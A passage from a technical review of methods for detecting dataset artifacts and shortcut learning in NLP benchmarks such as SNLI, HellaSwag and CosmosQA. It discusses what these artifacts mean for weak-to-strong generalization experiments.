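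Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words, so they set a strict threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5, to avoid chance findings. The first word would fall short of it, despite having the same share as the second. The third would pass easily, although it shifts the odds by less than three points and PMI would rank it far below the other two.

On SNLI, the test flagged many words that PMI misses, including very common ones. The two strongest signs of a neutral hypothesis were "for" and "to", and the strongest sign of entailment was "there". To see whether a model had learned these associations, the researchers gave single-word inputs to ALBERT, a language model fine-tuned on SNLI. Its average probability for "entailment" was 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. The difference was 12.5 points for contradiction and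 7.9 for neutral. The researchers caution that a model may treat a word differently in a full sentence.

They also show why collecting more data the same way doesn't help. Suppose a word has no real connection to either of two labels, but the people building the dataset discard a fraction $r$ of the examples that pair it with the label that feels wrong. Among the remaining examples with that word, the share with the other label is $1/(2-r)$, however large the dataset is. If they discard half, the share is two thirds. A larger dataset only raises $z$, which measures how strong the evidence for a pattern is, not how much the pattern helps a model.

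The test treats every association between a single word and a label as an artifact, which is debatable. A film review that contains "amazing" is usually positive. Gardner and colleagues reply that a competent reader wouldn't decide on that word alone, since it can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. Jacob Eisenstein argued in 2022 that such associations arise naturally in most language tasks and that deciding which ones are harmful takes knowledge of the subject. On either view, a person still has to judge the candidates that the test lists.

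### Finding longer patterns automatically

Word counts miss patterns in phrases and in the relation between two sentences. In *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022) search for such patterns in two steps. They first learn a probabilistic grammar, a set of weighted rules for building sentences, from the examples without their labels. For sentence pairs, the grammar builds both sentences together, so one rule can pair "man" in the premise with "woman" in the hypothesis. They then break each example down into the rules that most likely produced it, and rank the resulting fragments by how much information each gives about the label.

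In IMDb, a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the method found that many reviewers state their rating in the text. Of the 429 reviews with a phrase such as "3/10", 96.8% were negative. Less obviously, 76.7% of the 1,412 reviews that mention a length of time, such as "90 minutes", were also negative. In SNLI, 92.6% of the pairs in which one verb replaces another, such as "sitting" for "standing", were contradictions.

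That last pattern partly reflects what the words mean, because someone who is standing usually isn't sitting. Better evidence for a shortcut is a model doing worse on examples that have the pattern but not its usual label. Friedman and colleagues found that BERT, a language model from 2018, got 99.4% of the verb-swap examples right when the label was contradiction and 55.6% when it wasn't. BERT did worse on the exceptions for all 12 SNLI patterns in their comparison, though exceptions may also be harder in themselves.

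The method takes a lot of computation for long texts. The researchers had to leave out about 20% of SNLI and 30% of QQP, a set of paired questions from Quora, because those pairs were too long. The grammar also assumes that the two sentences have similar structures, which is reasonable for SNLI but less so for a question about a long passage.

### Using the model's own behavior

Another group of methods starts from how easily a model predicts each example. Adversarial filtering removes the examples that are too easy. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, study a version called AFLite:

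1. Fine-tune a language model on a tenth of the data, set that tenth aside, and use the model to convert every other example into a list of numbers.
2. Split these examples at random, train a simple linear classifier on one part, and have it predict the labels of the other. Repeat this with many random splits.
3. For each example, calculate how often the classifiers that hadn't trained on it predicted its label correctly.
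4. Remove the most predictable examples and return to step 2. Stop when too few predictable examples are left or the dataset has shrunk to a set size.

After filtering, the accuracy of RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, fell from 92.6% to 62.6% on SNLI. Filtering cut the training set from 550,000 examples to 92,000, but the smaller size explains little of the drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% when trained on 92,000 random examples. Its accuracy when given only the hypothesis fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, which suggests that filtering left some patterns in the hypotheses.

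AFLite removes examples that a model finds predictable, so it would lower accuracy even on a dataset with many simple examples and no artifacts. The 30-point drop in RoBERTa's accuracy therefore doesn't measure how much of that accuracy came from shortcuts. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may remove examples that are genuinely easy. Filtering can also create artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues had pointed out that if one deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels.

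Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, keep the whole dataset and map it. They record the probability that a model gives to each example's correct label after every pass through the training data. The average of these probabilities is the example's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability:

$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \hat\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big(p_e(y_i \mid x_i) - \hat\mu_i\big)^2}$$

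Here $E$ is the number of passes and $p_e$ is the model's probability after pass $e$. An example with probabilities 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9 has a confidence of 0.6 and a variability of about 0.31. The researchers call examples whose probability swings widely, like this one, ambiguous. They call examples with steadily high probabilities easy to learn and those with steadily low ones hard to learn.

Most of SNLI is easy to learn. A model trained on only the most ambiguous third scored 92.2% on the ordinary test set and 63.5% on a separately built diagnostic set. A model trained on all of SNLI scored 92.0% and 61.8%. When Gardner and colleagues applied their word test to the ambiguous examples, they found far fewer suspicious words than in a random sample of the same size. Artifacts therefore seem to be concentrated in the less ambiguous examples.

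A map can't show why an example falls where it does. An easy example may contain a shortcut or may just be simple. Many hard-to-learn examples are mislabelled, but a correctly labelled example that conflicts with a strong shortcut could fall in the same region. These two kinds of example would be especially hard to tell apart in a weak-to-strong experiment, where many training labels are wrong by design.

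Usable information measures how much a particular kind of model can learn about the label from a particular input. If someone encrypts a text, the information in it is still there, but a model that can't decrypt it can't use it. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, apply this idea to whole datasets and to single examples. They fine-tune one model on the inputs and labels, and a second copy on the labels with the inputs left blank. For input $x$ and correct label $y$, the usable information in bits is

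$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 p_{\text{with input}}(y) - \log_2 p_{\text{without input}}(y)$$

If seeing the input raises the probability of the correct label from 1/3 to 2/3, the input provides one bit. With three equally common labels, the most it can provide is about 1.58 bits. Repeating the calculation with altered inputs shows where the information is. These are the averages for BERT on SNLI:

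| Input | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| Both, with the words shuffled | 1.13 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| Only the hypothesis | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Only words that occur in both sentences | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Only the premise | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The hypothesis alone provides about half as much information as both sentences together, and shuffling the words removes less than a tenth of the information. Researchers still have to choose which alterations to try, so this method can miss the same patterns that a partial-input baseline misses. But because the measure depends on the model, it can show whether a strong student can use a pattern that its weak teacher can't.

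### Can a dataset pass the test and still contain shortcuts?

A partial-input baseline can detect only patterns in the part of the input it receives. Feng and colleagues showed this by hiding the answers to SNLI in a code. They added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, so that A with B meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction, and A with D meant neutral. Each code word occurred with all three labels, so a model given only one of the sentences could learn nothing from the code, but a model given both could get every answer from it.

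They then looked for a natural pattern of this kind by giving a hypothesis-only BERT model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. The gain of 4.5 points equals 15% of the examples the model had got wrong (29.9% of the total), which an audit would have counted as hard. In one of these examples, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". In the training data, premises that end in "camera" often describe children smiling at one.

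Feng and colleagues call the extra noun an artifact because a person would find it useless. That seems too strong for this example, since a person might guess that a child in front of a camera is smiling. But that is still a guess, and the label should depend on what the premise says. Their broader point doesn't depend on this example. A partial-input baseline tests for one suspected shortcut at a time, and nobody can list every possible shortcut in advance.

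The wrong answers in the SWAG dataset were chosen to fool a set of simple baseline classifiers, including some that saw only part of the input. BERT, a much stronger model that saw the whole input, still solved the dataset easily. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that a dataset can be too hard for the baselines and still contain patterns that a better model can use. BERT may instead have just been better at the task.

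Researchers can combine methods. Grammar induction can find some patterns that span two sentences, and researchers can use AFLite without knowing where a pattern is. These methods don't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts, so researchers can report only which patterns they looked for and which models they used.

### Does a successful baseline prove that there is a shortcut?

A model that does well on partial input may be doing something more sophisticated than matching words. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models the answer choices from multiple-choice tests without the questions. The models weren't trained on the tests but saw up to 25 solved examples in the prompt. Across three benchmarks, the models scored higher in 11 of 12 cases than they would have by always choosing the most common answer. The largest margin was 33 percentage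 points, for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning.

The researchers tested three explanations. The first was that the models had memorized the tests. If so, the models should be able to give the letter of the right answer even when all four choices are blank or identical, but they almost never beat the baseline.

The second was that some answers look right by themselves. To test this, the researchers showed the models one choice at a time and asked whether it was correct. On ARC, a set of school science questions, and MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, the models did worse than when they saw all four choices together, apparently because they had been comparing the choices. On HellaSwag, two of the three models in this comparison did better with single choices.

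The third possible explanation was that the models worked out the missing question. The researchers had each model write a question to fit the four choices and then answer it. This was about as accurate as choosing directly, and in 11 of 12 cases more accurate than answering an unrelated question. They then read 50 questions that Llama 2 had written for ARC before choosing the right answer. For 43 of them, one of the choices answered the invented question, and 42% of those 43 questions had the same meaning as the original. In 50 cases where Llama 2 chose a wrong answer, the invented question never matched the original.

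That is about 18 matches in 50 successes, so inferring the question can account for only part of the accuracy. The result also doesn't show that the models infer the question when they choose an answer directly, although the two methods tended to succeed on the same questions (average agreement of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Comparing the larger models with T5, an older model trained on the answer choices alone, helps to distinguish between the explanations. On ARC, T5 did little better than always choosing the most common answer, so patterns specific to the dataset probably explain little of the larger models' success there. On HellaSwag, T5 scored 72.1%, while Llama 2 scored 58.5% when given a few examples. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may reveal which answer is correct.

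The distinction matters less for a test of judgement, because a model that reconstructs the question has shown real ability but still hasn't shown that it can judge an answer to the question it was given. Reconstruction is also probably harder in most weak-to-strong experiments, because the format that Burns and colleagues introduced shows the model one answer at a time.

A model may not use an artifact even when the artifact is real, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out. That study tests models that judge where an AI agent's run went wrong. It moves one cue within a run and leaves the error in place, so any change in the model's answer must come from the cue. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) also uses altered examples to check whether models that see the whole input attend to all of it.

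### Swapping the evidence

*Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence* (Shao, 2026) is an audit focused on this distinction. It calculates two numbers for a benchmark. The first measures how well metadata, such as the question type, predicts the labels. It is the accuracy of a predictor that sees only the metadata, divided by the accuracy of the full system. The second measures whether the system needs the evidence. It is the drop in accuracy when each question keeps its label but has its evidence replaced with evidence from another example. Most of the results are averages over eight random reshufflings.

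The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell for a simple word-count classifier and for larger language models such as BERT. In FEVER, a model checks claims against passages from Wikipedia. HotpotQA's questions require several passages, but Shao replaced its labels with ones based on features such as the question type.

| Dataset | Word-count classifier | Language models |
|---|---|---|
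| SNLI | about −1 | 26 to 37 |
| FEVER | 13 | 63 to 68 |
| HotpotQA with new labels | about 0 | about 0 |

Someone who ran only the simple classifier would have concluded that SNLI's premises don't matter. The language models did use the premises, although one of them, SciBERT, still scored 59.8% from the hypothesis alone. So a dataset can contain a strong shortcut even when models also use the information they are supposed to use. On HotpotQA, 578 of the 600 test examples had the same label, so the models could ignore the evidence and lose almost no accuracy.

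Shao mainly argues that a metadata check can miss a benchmark in which the evidence is irrelevant. To demonstrate this, Shao built an artificial version of HotpotQA that had a moderate metadata score of 0.64, even though swapping the evidence made no difference. Shao found no existing benchmark that behaves this way, so the example shows that the problem is possible, but not that it is common.

The swap can also make a model look better than it is. A model that predicts entailment whenever the hypothesis shares enough words with the premise would do much worse with a random premise, even though it is following a shortcut. Shao says the test measures sensitivity to the evidence, not the quality of the reasoning.

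### Applying the checks to a weak-to-strong experiment

The contrast on SNLI between the word-count classifier and the language models resembles a teacher relying on a shortcut and its student relying on it less. Researchers could test for this in a weak-to-strong experiment by running a partial-input baseline for the teacher, the student and the ceiling model. The procedure below is a suggestion, not an established protocol.

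In the usual yes-or-no format, the partial input would be the answer without the question. Researchers would train answer-only versions of the teacher and the ceiling on correct labels. They would train the answer-only student on the same weak labels as the normal student, so that only its input changes. They would repeat this at every model size and compare the gains. Here are invented results for two datasets on which the normal models score the same:

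| Input | Teacher | Student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer, both datasets | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Answer only, dataset A | 64% | 64% | 65% |
| Answer only, dataset B | 52% | 61% | 65% |

In dataset A, the small model already uses nearly all the clues in the answers, so the student's ten-point gain is unlikely to come from a pattern there that its teacher missed. If the shortcut distorts PGR here, PGR is more likely to be too low than too high. In dataset B, only the larger models can use the pattern in the answers. A student could gain nine points without reading the questions, so PGR may be much too high.

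Dataset B would still not prove that the normal student used the pattern. Balepur and colleagues compared Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and found that larger models did better than smaller ones when they weren't shown the question. They suggest that larger models may exploit artifacts more, but larger models also know more and could reject some answers as implausible whatever the question was.

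To help settle this, researchers could use a version of Shao's swap, pairing each test answer with a question from another example and keeping the original labels. A model that judges whether the answer fits the question should then predict "no" almost every time, which scores 50% on a balanced test. A model that uses only the answer would score as well as before. If the normal student in dataset B still got 60% and its teacher 51%, the student would be using the answers in a way that its teacher wasn't. But it might do so only when the question doesn't fit the answer, so the swap can't show exactly how much of the original gain came from the pattern.

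## Do the benchmarks used in these experiments contain shortcuts?

Burns and colleagues took their language tasks from 22 public datasets. Before their paper appeared, other researchers had tested at least eight of these with part of the input hidden. Models did better than guessing on all eight, by about 3 to 32 percentage points.

Two of the papers that introduced these benchmarks also tested models on incomplete examples. For OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (2018) reports how often a small neural network picked the right answer without seeing the question. *BoolQ* (2019) gives BERT's accuracy with only the question and with only the passage. *Possible Stories* (2022) compares a new dataset with older ones, including CosmosQA and QuAIL, by training DeBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on the answer choices alone. In *What does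 BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on DREAM's answer choices but tested it on complete examples, which may understate how well a model can do from the answers alone. In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021) gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, each possible answer without its question and counted the most probable text as its choice. They didn't train it on the tasks.

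| Dataset | Task | Input | Accuracy | Guessing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | Questions about everyday stories | Answers | 57.2% | 25% | *Possible Stories* |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a description continues | Answers | 57.0% | 25% | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | Answers | 49.6% | 25% | *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* |
| PIQA | How to do practical tasks | Answers | 73.2% | 50% | Hoffmann and colleagues |
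| QuAIL | Questions about a passage | Answers | 39.6% | 25% | *Possible Stories* |
| DREAM | Questions about a dialogue | Answers | 41.5% | 33.3% | Si and colleagues |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | Passage | 66.7% | 62.2% | *BoolQ* |
| Social IQa | Questions about social situations | Answers | 36.3% | 33.3% | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| SciQ | Science exam questions | – | – | – | – |
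| ETHICS (justice, deontology, virtue, utilitarianism) | Four kinds of moral judgement | – | – | – | – |
| ANLI, round 2 | Natural language inference | – | – | – | – |
| PAWS | Whether two sentences mean the same | – | – | – | – |
| MultiRC | Questions about a paragraph | – | – | – | – |
| MC-TACO | When, how often and how long things happen | – | – | – | – |
| QuaRTz | How one quantity affects another | – | – | – | – |
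| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | – | – | – | – |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | – | – | – | – |
| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | – | – | – | – |
| Twitter Sentiment | Sentiment of tweets | – | – | – | – |

A dash means the table has no figure for a dataset, which may still contain artifacts. Each example in CoLA, SST-2 and Twitter Sentiment is a single text, so there is no question or passage to hide. Burns and colleagues cite the PAWS paper as the source of Twitter Sentiment, apparently by mistake, so it isn't clear which collection of tweets they used.

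The scores come from very different models, so small differences between the rows mean little. A model trained on the answers might also find clues that Gopher missed, for example in Social IQa.

### Where the clues come from

The OpenBookQA paper calls its answer-only model a "plausible answer detector". The model scores each choice by itself and can learn that "flying cats" is hardly ever the right answer to a science question. Two other models of similar complexity also saw the question and did no better, scoring 48.9% and 50.2%. The paper also says that people writing multiple-choice questions usually start from the right answer and then invent three wrong ones, which often resemble each other. A model that picked the odd one out scored 50.2%.

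CosmosQA has clues in its wording. *Possible Stories* applied the word test of Gardner and colleagues and found 84 words that passed the strict threshold, compared with none in its own dataset. Another strong indicator was the phrase "none of the above choices". According to *Cosmos QA* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, the makers put this phrase in place of the right answer in 2,369 questions that had turned out to be too easy, and in place of a wrong answer in 70% of the other 33,219 questions. By these figures, it is the right answer only about 9% of the times it appears.

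DeBERTa scored 72.5% on CosmosQA with only the stories hidden, and 87.8% with them shown. *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (2022) also finds that a model can answer many CosmosQA questions without the story, and attributes this to general knowledge. If the intended concept is reading comprehension, general knowledge is a shortcut, but if the intended concept is common sense, which CosmosQA was also meant to test, models are partly supposed to use general knowledge.

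DREAM's answer-only score is modest, but Si and colleagues found evidence of a different shortcut. BERT scored 62.8% after normal training and 62.2% after training without any of the questions. When they replaced the wrong answers in the test with scrambled sentences from the dialogue, the normally trained model's accuracy fell to 30.6%, slightly below guessing. A person would find this version trivial, because the wrong answers are gibberish. BERT apparently tended to pick whichever answer shared the most words with the dialogue, though the lack of scrambled answers in its training data may explain part of the drop. An answer-only baseline can't detect this shortcut, because it doesn't include the dialogue.

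BoolQ seems much cleaner. BERT got 64.5% from the question and 66.7% from the passage, when always giving the more common answer scores 62.2%.

### Datasets built to resist shortcuts

The makers of several of these datasets knew about artifacts and tried to prevent them. In *SocialIQA*, Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) asked workers to answer a different but related question, then used that answer as a wrong answer to the original question, so that right and wrong answers were written in the same style. For example, if the question is why someone leans towards a friend to tell a secret, a wrong answer might be a sensible answer to what happens next. Gopher's answer-only score of 36.3% suggests that this worked fairly well, at least against clues that a model can use without training.

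ANLI and PAWS target more specific weaknesses. People built ANLI by writing hypotheses that a trained model would misjudge, so any shortcut that misled that model should fail on many of the examples. PAWS contains pairs such as "a train from Oslo to Bergen" and "a train from Bergen to Oslo", which share every word but differ in meaning. A model that equates shared words with shared meaning will fail on them. Both designs work against shortcuts that somebody already knew about or that a particular model used, but protect less against patterns that only a later model can find.

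HellaSwag shows why relying on such designs is risky. Its correct endings come from video captions and how-to articles, and an early GPT model wrote the wrong ones. Its makers kept the wrong endings that fooled the models of the time but people could easily reject. People scored about 95%, and the best models scored below 50%. Two years later, Gopher picked the right ending more than half the time without being given the text it was supposed to continue.

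### HellaSwag without the question

*What the HellaSwag?* (Chizhov, Nee et al., 2025) examined all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's validation set, which most people use as the test set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet annotated each question for errors after being told which ending was supposed to be correct. It judged at least one wrong ending to be nonsense in 84.5% of questions, and the correct ending in only 1.5%. It found grammatical errors in at least one wrong ending in 39.4% of questions, and in the correct ending in 6.1%. Each question has three wrong endings and only one correct one, and Claude may have been more lenient towards the ending it was told was correct, but neither is likely to explain a gap as large as that between 84.5% and 1.5%.

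The annotations also revealed problems with the labels. Claude considered another ending as good as the official one in 21.1% of questions and disagreed with the official answer in 3.7%.

The researchers then removed the description that the endings were supposed to continue. Ten models chose the ending whose text they assigned the highest probability, and the two largest also chose from a numbered list. On average, 68% of the choices stayed the same without the description. The results were similar when the researchers replaced it with "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text. Many of the unchanged choices were wrong. This is evidence against memorization as the main explanation, because a model that had memorized the test would have chosen the right answers.

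The 68% figure is hard to interpret because a model that reads the description carefully will still often make the same choice without it, if the right ending is also the most sensible one by itself. Two sets of fairly accurate answers also have to agree on many questions. The table compares the agreement the researchers measured with the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The last column is calculated from their figures, assuming that the two sets of answers are otherwise unrelated and that mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong endings.

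| Model | Accuracy with description | Accuracy without | Same choice | Expected from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 46% | 37% | 71% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62% | 47% | 69% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84% | 62% | 71% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 87% | 65% | 74% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, from a list | 92% | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| OLMo 2 32B, from a list | 86% | 50% | 50% | 45% |

For the small models, agreement was far higher than expected, so the description apparently had little influence on their choices. When the large models chose from a list, agreement was only about five points higher than expected. Their accuracy without the description is better evidence of a problem, because it was between 50% and 70% when guessing would have given 25%.

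Length may be one of the clues. Llama 3.2 1B was right on 72% of questions when the correct ending was the longest and on 59% when a wrong ending was the longest. The models also often got the same questions right without the description, and all ten got the same 18% of questions right.

Chizhov and colleagues conclude that nobody should use HellaSwag in its current form to measure common sense. They released a filtered version, GoldenSwag, which keeps 1,525 questions. On these, the smaller models did worse than guessing without the description. But one filtering step discarded every question that at least seven of these same ten models had answered correctly without the description, so the result isn't independent proof that the filter removed the clues.

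### Clues that larger models use better

For weak-to-strong experiments, it matters whether the teacher can use these clues as well as the student can. Hoffmann and colleagues tested models of six sizes, all trained on the same data. Here are the smallest, with 44 million parameters, and the largest:

| Dataset | Input | 44 million | 280 billion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Question and answers | 28.0% | 79.1% | 51.1 |
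| | Answers only | 25.8% | 57.0% | 31.2 |
| PIQA | Question and answers | 62.6% | 80.5% | 17.9 |
| | Answers only | 60.2% | 73.2% | 13.0 |
| Social IQa | Question and answers | 42.0% | 50.2% | 8.2 |
| | Answers only | 35.5% | 36.3% | 0.8 |

On HellaSwag, the smallest model could do almost nothing with the endings alone, while the largest picked the right one more than half the time. A larger model can therefore make much of its improvement on HellaSwag and PIQA without seeing the question. If a student improved on its teacher in the same way, PGR would be too high. On Social IQa, the answer-only score hardly changed with model size, so a gain there would be more convincing.

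But a weak teacher is trained on the task, unlike these models. After training on CosmosQA's answers alone, DeBERTa picked the right one 57.2% of the time, so a model can learn such clues from correct labels. If the teacher has already learned them, the student has less left to discover, and PGR could be too low rather than too high.

A larger model's answer-only score may also reflect real knowledge. For example, putting candles in milk bottles painted with ghost faces sounds workable even to someone who doesn't know that the task was to make Halloween lanterns. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) finds that models that write out their reasoning also beat guessing when they see only the choices. The written reasoning often describes strategies more sophisticated than spotting a simple cue, though it may not match how the model reached its answer.

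An artifact in a dataset doesn't prove that a student used it, because a model can have two ways to reach the same answer. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the gap between full and answer-only accuracy grew with model size on all of their benchmarks, so larger models also got better at using the question. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) tested this more directly with altered questions that penalize a model for ignoring the question. A model that relied on the choices much more than other models did should drop in the ranking on these questions. The paper concluded that a model that does well without the question doesn't necessarily get its normal score from the choices alone. However, a ranking can't reveal a shortcut that all the models use equally, which is a real possibility when a student learns from its teacher's labels.

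### What the conversion to yes-or-no questions changes

Burns and colleagues changed the datasets before using them, so some of the published artifacts don't carry over. When they split multiple-choice questions into question-answer pairs, they kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers per question. If more than 55% of a dataset's examples had the same label, they randomly dropped examples with that label until the two labels were equally common. In BoolQ, 62% of the answers are the same, so it would have needed this step.

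The conversion removes any clue that depends on seeing the choices together. For instance, the right answer is always in the same position in the original SciQ files (*Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, 2026), but that position is lost when each answer becomes a separate example. A model also can't pick the odd one out of four answers when it sees only one.

Clues within a single answer remain after the questions are converted into question-answer pairs. OpenBookQA's plausible answer detector scored each choice separately, so it could score pairs the same way. Balancing the labels removes the advantage of always giving the more common label, but length, style and wording can still differ between right and wrong answers. One example is the phrase "none of the above choices" in CosmosQA. Suppose each question contributes its right answer and one wrong answer picked at random. By CosmosQA's own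 figures, the phrase would be the right answer in about 2,400 pairs and the wrong one in about 7,750. A model that always said "no" when it saw the phrase would be correct on 77% of those pairs, even though half of all pairs in the dataset are right.

The conversion might even strengthen a clue in ANLI, where Burns and colleagues combined two of the usual three labels, "neutral" and "contradiction". Gururangan and colleagues had found that in SNLI, negation is a sign of contradiction and a long hypothesis is a sign of neutrality. If those two labels were merged, both clues would point to the same answer. ANLI may not contain either pattern, though, since its hypotheses were written to fool a model.

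Because of these changes, the scores in the first table don't translate directly into accuracy on the yes-or-no versions. Running an answer-only baseline on the converted data would measure that accuracy for each dataset, and would take little compute compared with the experiments.

### Matching artifacts to results

Readers of the original paper can't check whether datasets with strong artifacts have unusually high or low PGR. Burns and colleagues list the 22 datasets, but for confidentiality they replace the names with randomly ordered numbers in the plots of individual results. A reader can see that the confidence loss recovered almost the whole gap on some datasets, but not whether HellaSwag was one of them.

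EleutherAI's replication is more useful for this purpose because the group published its code and used open models. It covered 25 datasets: the original 22, a second version of SciQ with supporting passages, and two additions. On the 21 datasets that left room for improvement, Llama 3 8B always outperformed its teacher, Qwen1.5 0.5B, but PGR varied widely. Testing whether artifacts matter requires such variation, but 21 datasets are few for separating the effect of artifacts from the effects of difficulty, size and subject.

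EleutherAI also tried several ways to make the student rely less on its teacher and more on what it had learned in pretraining. In one, the trained student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy learned from the new labels. Two rounds brought no consistent improvement. EleutherAI also trained simple classifiers on Llama's internal activations. Using the classifiers' predictions as labels, or discarding the 10% of examples on which they disagreed most with the teacher, worked worse than ordinary training.

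EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already elicit nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. But on a dataset with a strong artifact, a high score could reflect knowledge of the artifact as well as the subject. EleutherAI also notes that repeated relabelling might lead a student to the rule most salient to it, even if that rule is unrelated to the task.

On the other four datasets (three of the ETHICS subsets and OpenBookQA), all three models, including the small teacher, had a ROC AUC above 0.999. This means each model scored a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one more than 99.9% of the time. EleutherAI excluded these datasets from its other results because there was no gap left to recover.

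EleutherAI doesn't explain these scores. They are surprising for a model with half a billion parameters, especially on OpenBookQA, where the dataset's makers estimated human accuracy at about 92%. AUC and accuracy are different measures, but a near-perfect AUC is still hard to reconcile with that estimate. The known clues in the answers don't obviously explain the scores either, since the 2018 model that saw only the answers was wrong half the time. The cause could be in the data, in how EleutherAI converted it or in what the models saw during pretraining, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. It is also unclear whether Burns and colleagues had the same problem, because their plots don't identify the datasets.

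### Length and style in preference data

Burns and colleagues also trained models to predict which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred. Length and style are the obvious candidates for a shortcut in such data, because raters often favor replies that are longer or have more headings and lists. The model gives each reply a score, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the difference between them determines its prediction:

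$$p(\text{second reply preferred}) = \sigma(s_2 - s_1)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and it turns a difference of zero into 50%. If the score depends only on the number of words and rises with it, the model will always predict that people prefer the longer reply. In a dataset where people chose the longer reply 60% of the time, it would be 60% accurate without using the content of either reply.

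OpenAI's data is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how well picking the longer reply would do on it. On public preference data, they can check by counting how often the longer reply won, without training a model. Checking for style takes slightly more work because someone has to decide which features to count.

Even a high count would be ambiguous, since a longer reply may be better because it is more complete. Length is a legitimate clue if the aim is to predict people's preferences, which are what the labels record. It becomes an artifact if the aim is to judge which reply is more accurate or helpful and length alone swayed the raters. Researchers could partly separate the two cases by calculating PGR only on pairs of roughly equal length. If the student's advantage over its teacher disappeared on those pairs, it probably came from length.

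## What do contrast sets and challenge sets reveal that ordinary test sets do not?

Researchers usually make a test set by holding out a random part of a dataset, so the test set contains the same artifacts as the training set. In SNLI, for example, the word "cat" almost never appears in an entailment example in either set. To see whether a model relies on a shortcut, researchers need enough examples on which the shortcut fails. They can edit existing test examples, write new ones, or pick out the few such examples that a dataset already contains.

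### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts edit test examples just enough to change the correct answer. The experts, usually the dataset's makers, first listed the abilities it was meant to test. They then drew examples from the test set and made a small change to each involving one of those abilities, leaving any artifacts in place. They edited without seeing any model's responses, to avoid tailoring the results to one model's weaknesses. An edit typically took one to three minutes.

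One pair comes from MC-TACO, a dataset Burns and colleagues also used. In the original, a woman meets a former lover, Tom, who is now an alcoholic, and the task is to judge whether "every other night" is a likely answer to how often he drinks. In the edited version, Tom keeps very healthy habits, so the answer is no longer likely. The question and proposed answer are the same in both versions, so a model that ignores the story responds the same way to both and gets exactly one right.

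The same is true of any artifact that the edit leaves alone. On a yes-or-no task, the shortcut gives the same answer to both versions and is right once. A contrast set can therefore expose a shortcut that nobody suspected. To make use of this, Gardner and colleagues report consistency, which gives credit only if a model gets every version of an example right:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{sets with every version right}}{\text{all sets}}$$

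A model that always follows such a shortcut gets 50% of the examples in these pairs right, but its consistency is zero.

The researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets. Here are four of them, with some of the best models of the time:

| Dataset | Model | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
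| MC-TACO | RoBERTa | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| DROP (questions that need arithmetic) | MTMSN | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

The scores for IMDb and BoolQ are accuracies, while MC-TACO and DROP use other measures. Consistency is the lowest figure in every row, partly because a model must get every example in a set right. If BERT's mistakes on the original and edited film reviews were unrelated, it would get both right 79% of the time (0.938 × 0.842), which is close to the 77.8% it scored. BoolQ's sets contain almost five edits each, so its consistency isn't comparable with IMDb's.

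The edited examples might also just be harder. To check, the researchers took the tests themselves on four datasets. None of them answered examples they had edited. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, compared with 4.6 to 15.2 points for the models. Difficulty therefore explains some of the drop, but probably not most of it. The four datasets didn't include BoolQ or MC-TACO, the two that weak-to-strong researchers have used.

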